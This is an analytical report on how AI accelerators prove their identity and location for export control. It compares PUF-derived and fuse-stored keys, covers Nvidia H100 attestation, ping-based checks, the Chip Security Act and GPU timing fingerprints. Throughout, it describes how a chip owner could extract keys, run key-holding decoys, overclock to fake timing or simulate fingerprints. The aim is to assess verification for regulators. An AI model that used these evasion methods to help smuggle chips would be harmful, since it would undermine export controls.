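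This could decide whether the key stays secret when a thief finds a device switched off and cannot start it. But the owner of an AI chip can start it whenever and as often as needed. Once the chip is running, the PUF response is in ordinary memory, and the laser and probing attacks apply to it as they do to a stored key.

The PUF's advantage with the power off still has some value if the chip also has tamper sensors. Light sensors, voltage monitors and wire meshes that detect cuts usually work only while the chip has power. An attacker can therefore destroy the sensors while the chip is off and take as long as necessary to extract a key stored in fuses. Reading a PUF response eventually requires powering up the chip, and any sensors that still work could then make it erase the response or refuse to start.

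But the attacker can prepare for that moment. Because an SRAM PUF tolerates nearby damage, the attacker could thin the die or disable a sensor while the chip is off, then read the response later. Nedospasov and colleagues needed to power only part of the circuit, so an attacker might leave the sensors unpowered. Helfmeier and colleagues also cite attacks that overcame several physical sensors on commercial chips.

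Battery-backed memory lies between fuses and PUFs. It loses the key if its power fails, so a sensor can destroy the key by disconnecting the battery. In the FPGA attack, Krachenfels and colleagues switched off the main supply but kept the memory supply on throughout.

### Protective layers and modern packages

A PUF could resist invasive attacks much better if opening the chip changed the response. However, the response must also be repeatable, and Helfmeier and colleagues argue that a more robust response is less sensitive to tampering.

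A coating PUF avoids much of this conflict by measuring a protective layer instead of the transistors beneath it. The layer contains randomly distributed particles, and sensors on the chip derive the key from its electrical properties. Removing or piercing the layer changes the key. An active coating offers similar protection by blocking light, and the chip regularly checks that the coating is intact. Most of the attacks described here come through the back of the die, so that side needs protection as well. In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues knew of no active coating for the back that was ready for mass production. On an AI accelerator, the layer would lie between the die and the heat sink and would have to conduct several hundred watts of heat.

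A chip can also leave less to read by erasing the start-up bits as soon as it has derived the key, erasing the key after each signature, and cutting power to the PUF block. A clock monitor can detect an attempt to freeze the chip before it erases this data. These measures add little overhead and also protect stored keys, except for the permanent copy in the fuses.

The packaging of a modern GPU may discourage attackers. Gu and colleagues, who leave such attacks out of their threat model, argue that its many layers and dense connections make opening it difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That damage would matter more to a smuggler than to a researcher, because the smuggler wants to sell the chip afterwards. If extraction destroyed one chip in five, an owner who tried it on 100 accelerators worth $30,000 each would lose $600,000 in hardware.

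The argument is strongest for attacks that probe the connections inside the package, which are the ones Gu and colleagues mention. It is weaker for optical attacks, because removing the heat sink from a flip-chip package gives access to the back of the die. An attacker could also practise on broken or cheaper chips of the same design. The expensive work of finding where the key appears has to be done only once per model, but each chip with its own key must still be read separately.

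These experiments do not show how difficult it would be to read PUF values or stored keys out of an accelerator. They were done on microcontrollers, a smartcard chip and programmable chips, mostly made with processes of 40 nanometres or older. The most modern was the 20-nanometre FPGA, which held its key in cells about 400 times the area of an ordinary 5-nanometre SRAM cell. Smaller circuits should be harder to read directly, but a regulator would need tests on the actual accelerator to know how much harder.

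## How AI chips prove their identity now

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, proves which chip it is with a stored key. Nvidia built this identity check for confidential computing, which lets a company rent a GPU in someone else's data centre without the operator being able to read the company's data. Before the company sends anything secret, its software has to confirm that it is connected to a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware. A regulator checking whether an exported H100 is still where its licence allows would rely on the same key.

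### From the fuses to a signed report

Nvidia burns a device identity key into each H100's fuses during manufacture. The key is the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair, according to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). Nvidia keeps the public half and destroys all its copies of the private half. The private key therefore exists briefly outside the chip, and outsiders have to trust Nvidia that no copy survives.

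Nvidia has published few specifications, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted traffic. They conclude that only SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, can read the identity key. They tested how well the GPU protects data travelling to and from the main processor, but not how well it protects the fuses.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. To derive it, the GPU combines a secret from the fuses with measurements of its firmware, which are hashes of the code. The same firmware gives the same attestation key after every reset, and different firmware gives a different one. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which completes a chain of five certificates:

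| Certificate | Whose public key it contains | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | The GPU, with its device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's device identity key | Nvidia's provisioning authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's provisioning authority | Nvidia's authority for that GPU model | Driver |
| Model | Nvidia's authority for that GPU model | Nvidia's root authority | Driver |
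| Root | Nvidia's root authority | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but a compromised driver could supply a false one, so the verifier replaces it with its own copy. A full check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. It checks each signature in the certificate chain, up to its own copy of the root.
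3. It asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It obtains a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the random number, the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings.
5. It checks the signature and the random number.
6. It compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia for those versions, and rejects the GPU if any of them differ.

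Nvidia also offers a service that runs these checks for the customer. According to Nertney, the service stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same number from the same GPU. A customer without an internet connection can verify reports locally but may miss a recent revocation.

Revocation gives an export regulator little power over a smuggled chip. Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate, and the chip would fail every attestation. But an H100 with confidential computing switched off works as an ordinary GPU, so its user could train models on it for years without attesting it.

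### Newer chips and other makers

Nvidia changed part of this system in Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100. In the H100, a separate security processor starts the processor that manages the GPU. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that another processor, SEC2, can do this in Blackwell, and they think Nvidia is moving more of the early security checks to SEC2. The code does not show where a Blackwell GPU's private key comes from.

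Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switches that connect Blackwell GPUs in a GB200 system. The switches' private identity keys are in separate security chips, in security circuits inside a component, or in a trusted platform module (a standard type of security chip). Each key has a certificate chain leading to an Nvidia authority, and the signatures use 384-bit elliptic curves, as in the H100.

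The H100's identity key comes from fuses, not from a PUF. Kudva and colleagues designed 5-nanometre PUF circuits at Nvidia, so the company has studied the alternative, but a research circuit is not evidence that any product uses a PUF. Accelerators from AMD or Google may get their keys differently from the H100, so a regulator whose rules cover several makers would have to ask each of them where its private keys come from, who has held copies, and which attacks the design is meant to withstand.

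### A threat model for cloud customers

A design's threat model is the set of attacks it should withstand. For the H100, Nertney includes software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as plugging a recording device into the connection between the GPU and its server. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker may control the host computer, install other firmware on the GPU or remove it from the server. The threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the circuits inside, and denial-of-service attacks, which stop the system from working.

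These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly worries about a dishonest operator or an intruder in the operator's network. An operator who opened a GPU would probably ruin it, and could lose the whole business if customers found out. The GPU protects a customer's data with temporary keys, which it erases when it resets. Extracting the identity key could still help the operator pass off a fake GPU as genuine, but stealing data through a software flaw would usually be easier.

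An export-controlled GPU's identity key stays the same for the life of the chip. The GPU's owner has a stronger motive to extract the key because a copy could hide the GPU's sale. IOActive has already read the antifuses of a simpler chip, the RP2350.

Denial of service also matters more in export control than in cloud computing. A cloud customer whose GPU stops responding can rent another one. A regulator cannot tell whether the owner of an unresponsive GPU has sold it, put it in storage or had a power cut. If regulators tolerate long periods without a response, the owner can avoid the check by disconnecting the GPU.

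### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip's signed reply reaches the trusted server a time *t* after the server sent its random number, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip that signed it must be within 900 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

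Delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely follow the shortest route, and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can add more delay but cannot reduce the minimum travel time. By contrast, a GPS receiver can report a false position if someone nearby transmits imitation satellite signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes timing as much harder to fake than GPS. Timing is also much less precise, though IAPS considers it precise enough to be useful for export control.

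The timing precision required depends on the location. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about a millisecond to rule out every location in China. The chip may take longer than that just to sign the reply. Additional servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of each one.

Timing and signatures together expose some decoys, but not one that has a copy of the key:

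| What answers at the declared site | Signature | Reply time | Server's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real chip | Valid | Short | Chip is present (correct) |
| A computer that forwards messages to the real chip abroad | Valid | Long | Chip may be elsewhere (correct) |
| A computer without the key | Invalid | Short | Chip has not answered (correct) |
| A decoy with a copy of the key | Valid | Short | Chip is present (wrong) |

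The decoy can be any ordinary computer, since making the signatures doesn't require a GPU, and one computer could hold the keys of a thousand missing chips. It needs only each chip's device identity key. With that key, the owner can generate a new attestation key, sign a certificate for it and copy the firmware hashes from an old genuine report. Every step of the H100 check would succeed. A copy of the attestation key alone would be less useful, because a regulator could demand a firmware update, which would change the genuine chip's attestation key.

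A verifier might notice a copied key if the decoy and the real chip both answered from places too far apart to be the same chip, but the real chip does not have to answer. If only the decoy answered, the regulator's records would show a chip that passes every check, and the regulator would have no reason to ask Nvidia to revoke the certificate. Tee and Happel therefore call for replacing the key with a fingerprint of the hardware.

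Companies that sell location checks for export controls, such as GeoComply, have an interest in playing down this problem. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its true location. Timing a chip's reply helps with that comparison. But a claim that a key in a chip like the H100 cannot be extracted would go further than Nvidia's own threat model, which excludes the physical attacks an owner would use to extract it.

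### Ping-based checks compared with inspections

In a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an October interview that they had considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, timing and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

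The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The team also simulated the costs and the number of smuggled chips detected in more than 10 million scenarios. In every scenario, ping-based checks found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as physical inspections.

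CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends ping-based checks of the whole fleet and physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and that an independent company certified by the US Department of Commerce run the servers.

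A good decoy produces no leads, so inspectors who only follow up leads would miss it. Suppose an owner has sold 100 of 1,000 GPUs and left a computer in their place with copies of their keys. Ping-based verification would report all 1,000 as present. An inspector who picked 30 of the GPUs at random and asked to see them working would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. Some inspections should therefore be random, including at sites with perfect records.

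### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer without legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

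The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, ping-based checks and attestations by companies among the options. These attestations are statements from the company rather than signatures from the chip. The law would require only one mechanism, which Commerce would choose. The strength of the law would depend heavily on that choice, because a dishonest owner can sign a false statement far more easily than extract a key from a chip.

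Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. An owner with decoys would have time to borrow working GPUs for the day. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. But the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and adding a new identity circuit to an accelerator takes years, so the first ping-based checks would have to use the keys that chips already have.

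Opponents have also raised privacy concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for an earlier version, replied that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

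Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but other evidence supports his claim that tracking is feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of timing-based verification on H100s. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and assesses their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it would work against an owner who has opened the chip and copied its key.

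In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it along with two other bills on chip exports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so the provisions from March could still change.

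## Fingerprinting GPUs that have no built-in PUF

A decoy with a copy of a GPU's identity key can pass every ping-based location check. In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed identifying the GPU by its fingerprint instead, a chip-specific pattern in its physical behaviour that ordinary software can measure without a dedicated PUF circuit. Before a GPU goes on sale, the maker runs a measurement program on it and records the result. Later, a trusted server has the GPU run the program again, compares the two results and times the reply to calculate the GPU's maximum possible distance.

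The server starts each check with a new seed, a number that changes the details of the measurement, so that the owner can't replay an old fingerprint. The seed works like a PUF challenge and the fingerprint like a response, so the maker has to pick the seeds and record a fingerprint for each one at enrolment.

### Fingerprints for tracking web users

Much of the earlier work on GPU fingerprints comes from research on online privacy. Websites can track visitors without cookies by collecting details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts, but these details can't distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) distinguished some of these computers by timing their graphics chips. A web page draws several points at once and gives one of them a slow calculation, so the total drawing time depends mainly on the speed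 of the execution unit that handles that point. Repeating this with different points produces a profile of the units' speeds.

The team tested 88 devices in nine groups of similar models. Among ten desktop computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics cards, the best version of the method identified the right computer 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Among 23 computers with older Intel graphics, it was right 63.7 per cent of the time. The team also swapped the processors, which included the graphics units, between two computers. The classifier then matched each processor to the computer it had come from, so the pattern came from the chip and not from the rest of the machine.

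A seven-month trial on 2,550 volunteers' devices gave more modest results. After a single enrolment session per device, DrawnApart alone identified the right device 5.4 per cent of the time, about 100 times better than chance. Adding it to an existing tracking method raised the median time a website could follow a user from 17.5 to 28 days, assuming one visit a week.

Later methods measure the order in which parts of the GPU reach a shared resource, which is faster than timing a drawing. A prototype by Laor and colleagues identified computers in one of their ten-computer groups with 98 per cent accuracy in 150 milliseconds. Laor and Oren's *Poster* describes a successor that was up to 310 times faster than DrawnApart in tests on six identical computers and four identical phones. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and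 Florschütz (2025) used a shared counter to identify devices from a pool of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy. Across more than two million fingerprints, accuracy remained stable under various device conditions.

In *G-PUF*, Forlin, Husemann and colleagues (2020) wanted a PUF for authentication and key generation that needed only software, and based it on the errors a GPU makes. Its uniformity, the share of ones in the response, was 55.61 per cent. Its reliability was 90.09 per cent, which corresponds to a bit error rate of about 10 per cent, within the range SRAM PUFs have shown.

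Tracking a web user is easier than checking on a hostile owner. The user usually doesn't know about the measurement, so the website receives genuine timings. The owner of an exported GPU controls the computer that sends the reply and can falsify the result. Mistakes also matter little to an advertiser, while a regulator who failed to recognise 1 per cent of a million GPUs would have to investigate 10,000 false alarms. And a website can update its record at every visit, so even a fingerprint that lasts a month is useful. A regulator who accepted gradual changes in the same way might enrol a decoy.

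The regulator does have some technical advantages. The measurement can access the GPU directly instead of through a browser, and the regulator can require the owner to stop other work during the measurement. The regulator also knows which GPU should respond, so the server only has to compare the response with that GPU's enrolled record.

### A race to a shared counter

Tee and Happel adapted the counter method of Hohentanner and colleagues for data-centre GPUs. The Nvidia H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, processing units that work in parallel. In each round, the seed determines which thread on each unit takes part and how long it waits. The thread then adds 1 to a counter in shared memory and records the counter's previous value. The hardware performs these additions one at a time, so the recorded values show the order in which the threads arrived. The program runs many rounds, synchronises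 the units at intervals and joins all the recorded values into one fingerprint.

A simplified example with three units shows how the same seed can give different results on two chips. The times are illustrative and in clock cycles.

| Unit | Delay set by the seed | Travel time, chip 1 | Arrival, chip 1 | Value found | Travel time, chip 2 | Arrival, chip 2 | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
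| A | 20 | 250 | 270 | 0 | 262 | 282 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 265 | 275 | 2 | 255 | 265 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 272 | 272 | 1 | 270 | 270 | 1 |

With no delays, unit A would come first on chip 1, followed by B and then C. The seed moves C ahead of B, so a recording made with one seed isn't a valid response to a different seed.

Real GPUs have uneven travel times. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured how long each unit in an Nvidia L40 takes to fetch data from the chip's shared cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, depending on the unit and the part of the cache. A second L40 had nearly the same average, but its pattern across the units correlated with the first chip's at only 0.63, and a classifier distinguished the two chips every time. The paper measured single fetches without competition, but a unit with a slow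 path to the cache would probably also tend to reach a shared counter late.

Some of this difference may come from which units Nvidia has switched off. The L40's design has 144 units, and Nvidia enables 142 of them on each chip. There are only 10,296 ways to choose the two disabled units, so among a million L40s, about 100 would share each combination if all combinations were equally common. Telling individual chips apart therefore has to depend mostly on the finer differences in speed.

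### The test on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. This produced 480 fingerprints, each taking about 2.9 seconds. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the absolute differences between corresponding values. Fingerprints from the same GPU were usually much closer than fingerprints from different GPUs, but a GPU occasionally produced a fingerprint that differed substantially from its others.

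For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs for enrolment and two for verification, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. They assigned each verification fingerprint to the GPU with the closest enrolled fingerprint for that seed. This was correct 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). When they ran the measurement twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent). In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

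The interval for two runs is about what 240 independent successes would give. The 480 runs do make 240 separate pairs, but those pairs came from only 24 GPUs. Success on all 24 gives a lower limit of only about 86 per cent for the share of all H200s that the method can identify reliably.

The sample is also too small to show how often two GPUs have similar fingerprints. Even if none of its 276 pairs were confusable, about 1 per cent of all GPU pairs could be, and an owner of 1,000 GPUs would then have about ten that could stand in for any missing one. Using several seeds per check should reduce this risk, unless GPUs that are similar with one seed are also similar with others.

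The test also chose the closest match from a fixed list of 24 GPUs, so it would match a computer that is not on the list to one of them. A location check needs a limit on how far a reply may differ from the enrolled fingerprint, and the GPU's occasional outliers make that limit harder to set.

Eight runs per seed take about 23 seconds, so enrolling enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 100 minutes of factory time per GPU. The server would also have to keep its table of seeds and fingerprints secret, as it would for a challenge-response PUF.

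### Heat, ageing, updates and transport

Tee and Happel list as an open question whether a GPU's fingerprint stays stable over its life, including through changes in temperature, power cycling and transport. They tested rented GPUs and did not move any of them between servers, so differences in cooling or software between servers might have helped to tell the GPUs apart. Swapping GPUs between servers, as Laor and colleagues did with processors, would show whether they did.

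The nearest evidence on heat and load is mixed. Alpay and Başaran kept an L40 fully busy for an hour at 63 °C, and the average fetch time of its units drifted by at most 0.08 cycles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a similarly stable pattern during six hours of full load on an RTX 5090. But the finer details changed with load. Alpay and Başaran's classifier, trained to recognise individual units on an idle L40, identified only 8.5 per cent of them correctly when the chip was busy. Training it on a busy chip raised this to 91.4 per cent. A server would therefore have to control the GPU's workload during a check or enrol each GPU under several conditions.

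Restarts and software updates caused larger problems for DrawnApart. A classifier that Laor and colleagues trained on one group of computers was only 50.3 per cent accurate after a restart. Some computers kept their fingerprints, while others had fingerprints that changed considerably with each restart. Updating Chrome from version 80 to 81 reduced accuracy from about 90 to 60 per cent. Training on several versions restored it, but a GPU maker cannot enrol a chip with firmware that does not exist yet. Running the fingerprinting code closer to the hardware should avoid the effects of browser updates, although a new driver could still change how the GPU schedules its work.

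DrawnApart's laboratory tests covered only 26.4 to 37 °C, and Laor and Oren left the effect of time to future work. None of these experiments tracked a data-centre GPU over years. Ageing could change the order of arrival if it slowed some units or connections more than others, just as uneven ageing can flip a ring-oscillator bit.

### When one per cent is 2,900 kilometres

A location check has to separate the time a reply spends travelling from the time the GPU spends computing. In optical fibre, one millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres of distance. If *g* is the number of milliseconds that an owner can cut from the measurement, the extra distance the owner can hide is

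*d* = 100*g* kilometres

Making a 2.9-second measurement 1 per cent faster saves 29 milliseconds, which lets the owner move the GPU about 2,900 kilometres farther away over fibre. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The strict limit, set by the speed of light in a vacuum, would be 150 kilometres per millisecond, or 4,350 kilometres. To limit the uncertainty to 100 kilometres in fibre, the server would have to know the GPU's fastest possible run time to within one part in 2,900.

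Tee and Happel warn that an owner could raise the clock speed or improve the program. On a GPU running at 2 gigahertz, a 1 per cent increase is only 20 megahertz. Better cooling could also help the owner, if the server's time limit has to allow for honest owners' GPUs slowing down when they get hot.

The published program also begins with a warm-up, which an owner could skip by keeping the GPU warm between challenges. If the warm-up took a tenth of the run, skipping it would save 290 milliseconds, enough to hide a move to anywhere on Earth. The server could prevent this by sending the seed only after the warm-up and timing only the race.

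Shorter measurements reduce the problem in proportion:

| Measurement | Time | Gain from running 1% faster | Extra distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tee and Happel, H200 | 2.9 seconds | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| Laor and colleagues, prototype on desktop computers | 150 ms | 1.5 ms | 150 km |
| Laor and Oren, phones | About 52 ms | 0.5 ms | 52 km |

The faster methods had to distinguish between only a few devices, and nobody has shown that they would work on a large fleet of H200s. A server could instead divide a long measurement into short rounds, send a new seed for each and time every reply. Speeding up a 10-millisecond round by 1 per cent would let the owner hide only about 10 kilometres of distance, although the owner could also try to shorten the time needed to start each round.

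Timed computation has worked as a security check over shorter distances. *SAGE* (2022) tested a way to detect altered code on a GPU, in which an Nvidia A100 had to return the correct checksum of 524,288 bytes before a deadline. The verifier ran on the main processor of the same server, so it did not have to distinguish a slow computation from a long transmission time.

Alpay and Alpay kept the two measurements separate. They timed ordinary network replies to 168 public measurement points, and this placed a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre. They then used a hash to bind this evidence to the GPU's latency pattern, which they argue prevents another machine from answering for the GPU. But the network timing locates whatever computer answers at that address, and an owner could supply a recorded latency pattern because the pattern does not depend on a seed. They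 say that a host with physical control can defeat the check, and they limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts.

### Answering without the GPU

Tee and Happel say that an owner must not be able to simulate or predict the GPU's result within the expected time, even with the program and other GPUs' results for the same seed. Otherwise, a decoy could calculate the fingerprint. Tee and Happel have not yet tested the method against such an attack. Nvidia does not publish the details of its GPUs, so they developed the program by trial and error, and it is unclear what a simulator would need to reproduce.

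In the three-unit example, someone who knows the travel times can predict the arrival order for any new seed by adding the seed's delays and sorting the totals. If the real race worked the same way, 132 travel times would describe an H200, and a computer could sort 132 arrivals in microseconds. The owner could estimate the travel times from practice runs, at nearly 30,000 a day, much as learned models recover the delays in an arbiter PUF. Competition between units that arrive almost together may make the real race harder to predict.

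The L40 measurements suggest that the GPU's travel times, at least, have a simple structure. Alpay and Başaran recorded 36,352 average fetch times, one for each combination of 142 units and 256 cache locations. A model with one number for each unit and one for each location explained 87 per cent of the variation. Adding a second number for each raised this to 98 per cent, so about 800 numbers describe nearly the whole pattern.

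An owner might also use one genuine GPU to imitate another. In the example, adding 22 cycles to unit A's delay and 8 to unit C's makes chip 1 give the same order as chip 2 for every seed. If this worked on an H200, one GPU left at the declared site could answer challenges for many that the owner had sold. The server could make this harder by challenging all of an owner's GPUs at once.

Seeds must be unpredictable as well, or the owner could run them all before selling the GPU. A large range of possible seeds prevents this only if the list chosen at enrolment stays secret. The maker should also use different seeds for each GPU. Otherwise, an owner who saw a seed in one GPU's check could run it on the others and save the results.

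Tee and Happel accept that proving any one program secure may be difficult. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and rotating them, so that an owner who has broken all the known ones could still face an unknown one in the next check. This would make cheating harder, particularly if the programs measured different parts of the GPU. If they all depended on the same travel times, one simulator might defeat them all.

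The maker would also have to run every program on every GPU before sale, because the server needs an enrolled fingerprint to compare against. The set of programs available for checking a given GPU is therefore fixed when it ships, and each check reveals one of them to the owner. To use a program written later, the regulator would have to enrol the GPU again under supervision.

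## PUF-derived keys compared with stored keys

Nobody has yet tested software fingerprints against an owner who tries to cheat, so ping-based checks still depend on a secret key inside the chip. A designer can write that key into fuses or derive it from a PUF. The usual argument for the PUF has four steps:

1. A chip that is switched off contains no secret key.
2. Nobody can therefore read the key out of the chip.
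3. Nobody can copy the physical structure that produces the key.
4. The chip's identity therefore cannot move to a decoy.

### Where the argument fails

Synopsys' *What is a Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)?* states that with the power off, "no secret key is present in any form of memory". Synopsys bought Intrinsic ID, the best-established seller of SRAM PUFs, in 2024. The statement is true of a key derived directly from an SRAM PUF, once the power has been off long enough for the memory to lose its contents. The transistor mismatches that determine the key remain, but they are far harder to read than a programmed fuse.

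The key is therefore hard to read from a chip that stays off, but the chip has to produce it to sign anything. Microchip's *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* describes PUF-derived keys as present only "during a very short time window". The owner of an accelerator gets such a window every time it restarts.

If the start-up values stay in memory for only 10 milliseconds, that is too short to capture an image at the speed of the published laser attacks, which took at least two minutes per image. But nearly the same values reappear in the same cells each time, so an attacker could in principle scan a small part of the memory at each start-up. Two minutes of scanning would take 12,000 start-ups, or about 33 hours at one start-up every ten seconds. If the attacker could freeze the chip's clock at the right moment, a single start-up might be enough.

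The PUF's error correction would also correct an attacker's reading errors. With the code from the earlier worked example, a reading that differed from the enrolled response in 15 per cent of the cells would almost always give the exact key. Misreading 15 per cent of the bits in a 384-bit stored key would leave about 58 errors, far too many to find by trial and error.

Nobody can copy a chip's exact arrangement of atoms, but Helfmeier and colleagues made one chip give another's SRAM response without doing so. In a talk summarised in SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security said that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate SRAM PUFs by measuring them. He proposed an AI-based "liveness test" that checks for the noise and drift of a real device. However, a decoy could add artificial noise and drift, and a remote verifier cannot run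 the test on a PUF whose response stays inside the chip.

Some sellers claim much more for other kinds of PUF. Analog Devices' *ChipDNA Embedded Security PUF Technology* calls the product "immune to all known invasive attack tools and capabilities", because probing the PUF circuit changes the value it produces. This could stop attacks that work on SRAM. But an attacker could also look for the key in the circuit that calculates signatures, where probing might not disturb the PUF.

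Anyone with the private key could make a decoy, even if nobody could copy the PUF's physical structure. The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that nobody can extract the key from a running chip. The security of a stored key depends on the same premise, and also requires that nobody can read its fuses when the chip is off.

What a PUF does is remove one of the attacker's options and add another. Let *F* be the cost of reading the key from the fuses, *R* the cost of reading it while the chip uses it, and *E* the cost of exploiting the PUF's start-up values or error correction. An attacker will choose the cheapest method, so the cost of obtaining the key is

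min(*F*, *R*) for a stored key

min(*R*, *E*) for a PUF-derived key

The following costs are invented, but they show how the comparison can go either way:

| Easiest target | *F* | *R* | *E* | Stored key | PUF-derived key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | $50,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Key in use | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Error correction | $300,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

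It is unclear which row is closest to a real accelerator. IOActive read the antifuses of a microcontroller, Krachenfels and colleagues read keys from running chips, and Tebelmann and colleagues recovered a PUF-derived key from an FPGA's emissions. These experiments used different chips, so their costs cannot be compared directly.

### Encrypting a stored key with a PUF

Programmable chips commonly use a PUF to encrypt another key, which they then store. *External Secure Storage Using the PUF* (Menhorn, 2021) describes this hybrid design in the Zynq UltraScale+, a chip from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The customer's key decrypts the chip's start-up software. The chip encrypts that key with a second key, produced by the PUF, and stores the encrypted copy in fuses or alongside the software. At each start-up, the chip recreates the PUF key, decrypts the customer's key and uses that to decrypt the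 software.

AMD's *BIF File for Black Key Stored in eFUSE* (2021) describes storing an encrypted key in the chip's fuses, for customers who want their key "stored encrypted when not in use". This is a more modest claim than unclonable identity. An attacker who reads the fuses gets only the encrypted key, but the decrypted key still appears in the chip while it is running.

According to Intel's *AN 886*, customers using Agilex 7 FPGAs can store the encryption key permanently in fuses, keep it in battery-backed memory that they can wipe, or encrypt it with the PUF and store it in flash memory. The PUF comes from Intrinsic ID, and customers must buy a separate licence for it, according to Intel's *Intrinsic ID PUF AES Root Key Provisioning*. Altera, Intel's former FPGA division, describes the PUF in *Security* as a way to encrypt keys "to further obscure them".

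Microchip also licenses Intrinsic ID's technology, and NXP sells microcontrollers with SRAM PUFs. One Microchip design generates a 256-bit key from the start-up state of the SRAM and can send keys derived from it directly to a security module. Microchip's *Key Generation* notes that the processor and debugger cannot read these derived keys during the transfer. A command described in Microchip's *PUF Operations* removes all key material from the PUF circuit after use. These measures protect well against malicious software and shorten the time available for a physical attack.

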